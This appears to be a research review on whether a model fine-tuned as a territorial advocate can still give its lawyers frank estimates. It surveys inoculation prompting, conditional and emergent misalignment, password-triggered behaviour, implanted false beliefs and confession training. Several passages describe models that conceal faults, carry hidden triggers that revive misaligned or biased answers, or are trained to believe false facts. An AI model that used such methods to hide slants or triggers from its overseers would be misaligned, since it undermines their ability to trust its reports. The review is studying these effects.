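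"Accuracy" here means agreement with Wikipedia about which claimant a territory belongs to. That is a reasonable check on a model that has been given government news, but it unfairly favors Wikipedia when the two are compared as sources. Retrieving Wikipedia articles improved the score in seven of eight cases, as expected, since the answer key also came from Wikipedia.

Accuracy fell most when the models drew on state media from all the claimants at once, although their answers became more consistent between languages. Supplying the ministry's model with both governments' press releases might therefore make its advice more consistent without improving it. Li and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and newer ones may handle conflicting sources better.

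### Why the comparison with an advocate is loose

Censorship training aims to keep a model away from forbidden facts, whereas the ministry wants its model to present real evidence as convincingly as possible. Censorship training could therefore damage a model's factual answers more than training it to write careful briefs would. It could also do less damage to the model's assessments of how strong an argument is, because it gives the model little practice in arguing for one side.

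Researchers also lack a copy of most of these models from just before the political training. The American company Perplexity offers a rough substitute, a version of DeepSeek-R1 called R1-1776 that it retrained to remove the censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) compared the two models on sensitive questions, and OpenAI's o3, acting as judge, rated DeepSeek-R1's answers as more factually accurate in 62.5% of cases. Retraining evidently didn't restore an earlier, more accurate model. Retraining an advocacy model to remove its slant may likewise introduce new errors, which is another reason for the ministry to keep a copy from before the advocacy training.

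Where a model has no such copy, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) offers a way to find the topics on which it behaves unusually. The method involves training a second model to reproduce the first one's internal activity on everyday prompts, then looking for prompts where the two still differ. In a test on Qwen2.5, politically sensitive prompts ranked well above chance. The method can show the ministry where to look, but a difference in internal activity doesn't establish that the model's answers are wrong.

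The effects of later training are also hard to separate from those of the text a model was first trained on. Waight and colleagues compared a large public collection of Chinese web pages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found substantial overlap in 1.64% of the pages, and in as many as 24% of those that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so filtering out official websites would miss most of them. Messing, a co-author, later reported that newer models complete phrases from state media at much higher rates than the models in the original study.

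Training data can give answers a national tilt even when no government is involved. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven American, Chinese and European models who had invented things such as the radio. The models named Alexander Popov, the Russian claimant to the radio, in 85% of answers to questions in Russian, but in about half of answers in other languages. Some of what a Chinese model says about China in Chinese will have a similar origin. But this can't explain all of Frank's results, because Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 1.83 and GLM-4 1.08 on the same Chinese questions, far below the Qwen models.

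The same model can answer differently depending on where it runs. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about topics that are sensitive in China. R1's answers differed significantly from the other models' answers, but the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service gave answers that did not. Some behaviour that looks like the result of training may therefore come from the instructions or filters around a model, which an operator can change without retraining it.

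## Whether training can confine advocacy to its role

The ministry wants a model that argues for the island when assigned to advocate and gives a sound estimate when the lawyers ask for one. Developers can try to achieve this in several ways, from giving the model a written instruction without changing its weights to training that directly rewards honest answers. Most of these methods face the same difficulty because the lawyers' question names the state, the island and the treaties, so it closely resembles the requests the model learned to answer as an advocate.

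### Leaving the original weights alone

A system prompt does not change the model's weights, so when the lawyers open a new conversation without the advocate's instructions, the original model answers their questions, including those that name the state. A prompted advocate is somewhat less persuasive than a trained one, since further training gained more than better prompts did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A ministry that can accept the smaller gain needs only a system prompt.

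An adapter offers the same protection with more persuasive power. The ministry trains the adapter on its briefs, then switches it on for journalists and off for lawyers. The lawyers' question can't trigger the advocacy, even if it closely resembles the briefs, because the adapter's weights are not in use.

The ministry then has one model with two settings, and its lawyers get their assessments from the setting that wasn't trained on the briefs. If the briefs cite a genuine treaty that was new to the model, those assessments won't include it. The lawyers can paste the treaty into their question, or the ministry can train a second adapter on neutral text about the dispute, as with the control model used to measure drift.

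The separation also depends on how the model is deployed and used. A supplier may merge the adapter into the weights to make the model run faster, and then it can no longer be switched off. An official may ask for a forecast in a window where the adapter is on, and the answer will look no different from one given with it off. The methods that follow are for a ministry that wants one set of weights to do both jobs, perhaps because its staff draft and assess with the same tool.

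### Asking for the slant during training

In *inoculation prompting*, the training examples include an instruction that asks for a trait the developer doesn't want. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Two groups tested the idea at the same time and published papers with the same main title in October 2025.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model answered unrelated questions the same way. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

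The result depended on the wording of the system prompt. A small Qwen model trained with the Spanish instruction gave 75% of its answers in capitalised English when the system prompt described a helpful assistant and asked it to be concise, but 35% without the request to be concise.

Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to how surprising the training text is to the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights most where the model predicts the text badly. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish answers likely from the start, so training has little to correct. The capital letters are still surprising, so the model learns to use them. The instruction's meaning matters, since a similar one that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour gave no protection.

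The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example of insecure code. The trained model still wrote insecure code, but its broader misalignment almost disappeared. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that broader misalignment fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

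Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch the mechanism as a formula:

change in ordinary use = *k* × (level in the training text − level the instruction already produces)

Here *k* is the share of what the model learns under the instruction that carries over to use without it. In a small test on GPT-4.1 mini, *k* was usually close to 1. To take invented numbers, suppose the ministry's briefs imply a 90% chance of winning in court, the model's frank estimate before training is 60%, and *k* is 1.

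| Instruction in every training example | Estimate the untrained model gives under it | Change from training | Frank estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | +30 | 90% |
| "Present our claim favourably" | 75% | +15 | 75% |
| "Make the strongest case for our claim" | 88% | +2 | 62% |
| "Our claim is beyond all doubt" | 95% | −5 | 55% |

The bottom row shows that an instruction can be too strong. It makes the untrained model more one-sided than the briefs, so training reduces the slant and leaves the model too pessimistic. Wichers and colleagues saw one such reversal. The formula is rough, because it assumes that training continues until the model matches the text perfectly, but it suggests an easy test. The ministry can try several instructions on the original model and choose one that produces about as much slant as the briefs contain. In four of the experiments by Wichers and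 colleagues, instructions that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to give more protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

### Rude persuaders and biased reviewers

One of those experiments used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Wichers and colleagues selected replies that were both persuasive and abusive, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 24,000 examples. They wanted the model to learn to persuade without becoming abusive.

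Four of the five instructions tested, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response", made the trained model less abusive in ordinary use than a model that was trained normally and then asked to behave well. A separate model used as a judge also rated the replies slightly more persuasive with these four instructions. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would set off an automatic moderation system, did not help.

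Rudeness is easy to separate from persuasion, but one-sidedness is much harder because a brief often persuades by what it leaves out. In another test by Wichers and colleagues, an instruction to be playful also stopped the model from learning empathy, since playful replies tend to be warm. An instruction to be one-sided might likewise stop the ministry's model from becoming more persuasive in ordinary use. That would be a bigger problem for most developers than for the ministry, which can put the instruction back whenever it wants an advocate.

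An experiment on restaurant reviews is closer to what the lawyers need, because it tested a judgement rather than a manner of speaking. A Llama model learned to score how favourable each review was, from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. The model learned to overrate reviews that mentioned ambiance, much as the ministry's model might overrate anything that helps the home state. On test reviews with the pattern reversed, the best instruction restored most of the accuracy lost by training on the biased data.

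Instructions that described the bias worked better than instructions to give certain reviews a higher score. By analogy, the ministry should write "These briefs rate our claim above what the evidence supports" rather than "Rate our claim highly". However, the bias in a legal brief is more complicated than a rule about one word, and nobody has tested inoculation on a model's forecasts.

The instruction also has to specify the right fault. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which it praised users for correct sums, and it learned to agree with wrong sums too. Training it with instructions to praise users reduced the praise, but the model still agreed with wrong answers. If the ministry's instruction covered only a confident tone, the trained model might sound modest and still answer 80%.

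Even the right instruction may stop a model from endorsing an error without leading it to state the truth. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested the method on a rebuilt version of the same arithmetic task and found that it rarely led models to correct the user properly. A model that only stops endorsing the ministry's claim doesn't give the lawyers the 60% figure they need.

### How the slant comes back

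Inoculation leaves the unwanted trait in the model, tied to the training instruction, and other prompts can trigger it. *Conditional misalignment* tested the method on three sets of bad training data. The models behaved well on standard questions but became misaligned under the training instruction, under harmless instructions of a similar form, and even under instructions with the opposite meaning.

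This is a problem for the ministry, because the natural way to ask for a frank assessment is to tell the model not to advocate. If every training example began with "Make the strongest case for our claim", then "Do not make the case for our claim, just assess it" repeats most of the words associated with advocacy. Asking how the court would rule avoids those words, but the question still names the island, which is the subject of the training data. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found that prompts about the subject of the training data could also bring the trait back. One such prompt placed a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports in a sports equipment shop.

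The same problem weakens the best evidence for putting an open assignment in every training example. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code that users had openly requested for teaching, and the model seemed unharmed. But when Tan and colleagues gave a model trained on that data the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", a small fraction of its answers were misaligned. The original model, without this training, gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt. *Conditional misalignment* reports a significant effect of this kind in GPT-4.1. The open requests made the damage harder to find but did not prevent all of it.

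Several training choices affect how much leaks. *Conditional misalignment* found less leakage, though still some, when the model itself had written the training answers or when the answers included reasoning. Wichers and colleagues saw preliminary signs, including on the Reddit data, that longer training weakens the protection, perhaps because it overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. A ministry that keeps training until its advocate is as persuasive as possible would face this problem.

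Both October papers tested only fine-tuning on examples. In reinforcement learning, cheating on tasks can cause emergent misalignment, and Riché and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which inoculation cut that misalignment by 75% to 90%. Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions worked well there, whereas fine-tuning on examples needed instructions that described the exact misbehaviour. A ministry that trains its advocate by rewarding persuasion may therefore not have to predict every trick the model will learn.

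Traits that the developer wants can also become tied to the instruction. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, studied seven setups and found that rewording the instruction from one example to the next can restore wanted traits in ordinary use, but also brings back some unwanted ones. In ordinary use, the ministry wants the model to know the real treaties in its briefs. If every brief follows the same instruction to advocate, the model may have trouble recalling some of that knowledge when the lawyers ask without that instruction.

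### Replacing the instruction with an adapter

Riché and colleagues remove the instruction. They first train an adapter on text, possibly from an unrelated source, that shows only the unwanted trait. They attach this adapter, freeze its weights, and train a second adapter on the real data. Because the frozen adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

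In three setups, models were tested for leakage under four kinds of prompt: those that negated the usual inoculation instruction, copied its structure, shared its keywords, or concerned the subject of the training data. Models trained with inoculation prompting leaked under all four. The basic adapter method added no leakage, and an automated search for prompts that bring out harmful answers found no behavior that the original model didn't already show. A frozen adapter filled with random numbers gave no protection, so the adapter's content matters.

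The basic version kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting. Two variants that adjust the frozen adapter's strength for each input kept more, but they also leaked more of the unwanted trait. Averaged over nine setups, the adapter methods offered the best trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and losing the unwanted one, but the margins of error are too wide to show how large the advantage is.

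The ministry could adapt the method by training the first adapter on partisan briefs from other countries' disputes and the second on its own briefs. The model would act as an advocate when both adapters were switched on. With only the second on, it might know the treaties without the slant. Because this method uses no advocacy instruction, a question that named the state could not trigger the slant by resembling one. Riché and colleagues always discarded the first adapter after training, so nobody has tested this arrangement.

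### Showing the model how to behave without the instruction

Ordinary inoculation puts the same instruction in front of every training example, so the model never sees how it should behave without the instruction. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) correct this with stratified inoculation. They take the 5% of examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one and repeat them until they make up a quarter of the training. They give each of these clean examples one of many ordinary prompts, including direct negations of the instruction, and keep the instruction on the remaining examples.

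Dymkiewicz and colleagues found less unwanted behaviour in all six of their setups when prompts didn't ask for it, and the models kept more of the wanted behaviour on average. Repetition alone didn't explain the gain, because results improved less when the researchers repeated the same clean examples but left the instruction in front of them. Even a clean set of 1% helped if they repeated it often enough.

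For the ministry, the clean examples would be candid assessments of the island claim, given in response to prompts like those its lawyers use. The model would then learn to give a sound estimate when a prompt includes the phrase "Do not make the case for our claim."

The quality of those assessments matters more than their number. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues let tainted examples into the clean set, leakage rose substantially, but treating clean examples as tainted did little harm. If the officials who write the assessments are biased by their role, the model would learn that bias under the prompts meant to remove it. The experiment introduced errors at random, whereas officials would tend to err in their own state's favour, which may be worse. The ministry should leave out any assessment it has reason to doubt.

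Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tied the unwanted behaviour to a password inside the instruction. The instruction produced much less of it when the password was wrong or missing. A ministry could give the password only to the software that writes for journalists and delete it from anything the lawyers type. The researchers didn't search systematically for other prompts that might produce the behaviour without the password.

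### Deep belief behind a boundary

A stricter test of confinement is whether a model can fully accept a claim in one setting and remain unaffected by it in others. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build such a model so that safety researchers could give it false beliefs without retraining it each time. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subjects, and documents that treated each fact as true. They then trained Qwen3 8B on the documents, each of which began with the matching false fact in a tag.

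They then put facts that the model had never seen in the tag and measured how often its answers relied on those facts without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. For example, given a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023.

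Sutradhar and Roger also looked for hidden doubt using a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it points towards. They counted how many of the top ten words were words such as "wrong" and "mistaken". Just after a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words. The trained model averaged 0.013, about the same as after a true fact.

Outside the tag, the trained model largely kept its ability to tell real things from invented ones. The researchers tested this by asking whether things such as the mineral olivine and the invented mineral orrenite were real. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.94 and the trained model 0.84. Models trained in the usual way to believe a single false fact averaged only 0.62.

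Training can therefore confine advocacy to a role fairly well, even when the model deeply believes what it argues in that role. This should encourage the ministry, but it also means that the lawyers might find no doubt to recover while the model is in the advocate's role, and would have to take it out of that role.

Training also removed some scepticism outside the tag. When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count of doubting words fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones. Keeping the effect within the tag also depended on neutral data. A model trained on the documents alone accepted false facts at a rate of 0.56 with no tag present. To prevent this, the researchers added ordinary requests with the original model's own answers, including some where the tag was empty or contained an irrelevant fact.

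A larger model trained for advocacy might keep better track of which claims belong to its advocacy role. A model with 27 billion parameters went along with the tag about 90% of the time, but in most of those answers it told the user where the fact had come from.

The experiment trained the model on thousands of unrelated facts, so it learned to trust whatever the tag contained, and no single fact mattered much. The ministry's plan differs in an important way because it would repeat one claim thousands of times. To copy the experiment more closely, the ministry could train on briefs for many states in many disputes, each with the state's position in a tag, and supply its own claim only when it needs an advocate. A frank question that named the island would then be no more like the training than a question about any other dispute.

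### Rewarding frank answers separately

Developers can also train honesty directly by scoring it separately. In December 2025, OpenAI described one such method, called *confessions*. After the model answers a request, it receives a second request to report where the answer broke its instructions. The score for this report depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the score for the answer, so the model gains nothing by hiding a fault. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way, and the model often admitted to faults that its answers had concealed. The training made its reports modestly more honest.

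The ministry could reward its advocate for persuading readers and, in separate exercises, for forecasting well. In the forecasting exercises, the model would estimate how courts ruled in cases it had not seen, and its Brier score would set the reward. The ministry would have to keep the two scores separate, because if a candid forecast lowered the advocacy score, training would bias forecasts towards the position the model argues. The two skills can develop separately, as they did when Wei and colleagues' prosecutor practised judging statements.

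Forecasting exercises would catch errors that a model can't confess to because it doesn't recognise them. If advocacy training has changed how the model weighs the treaties, it will report an estimate of 80% without reservation, but it will still lose points when its forecasts are scored against real rulings. Finding enough rulings is difficult because few territorial disputes reach a court. The exercises also have to include questions that name the home state, or the model may learn to forecast well only about other states.

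### Neutral data on the wrong subject

The simplest safeguard is to mix ordinary examples into the training data. Graham and colleagues weakened a political shift this way, but good test results afterwards can be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* describes a set of recipes in which all the fish dishes, and only those, contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mixture with 20% fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its TruthfulQA score did not fall.

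Mentioning the sea in the same questions changed the results. The answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

Training on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations had a similar effect on DeepSeek-V3.1 and left even more misalignment hidden in GPT-4o. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked it to write its answer as code. Training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code did not remove the problem either.

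The island could become a cue, as the fish did. If all the one-sided examples are about the island and all the balanced ones are about cooking or contract law, the model can choose which kind of answer to give from the subject alone. It would then pass a test on general knowledge, and perhaps one on other countries' disputes, but still give the lawyers a biased estimate on the one question they care about. The neutral data therefore has to include frank assessments of the island claim, based on the same treaties as the briefs, so that only the advocate's instruction separates the two.
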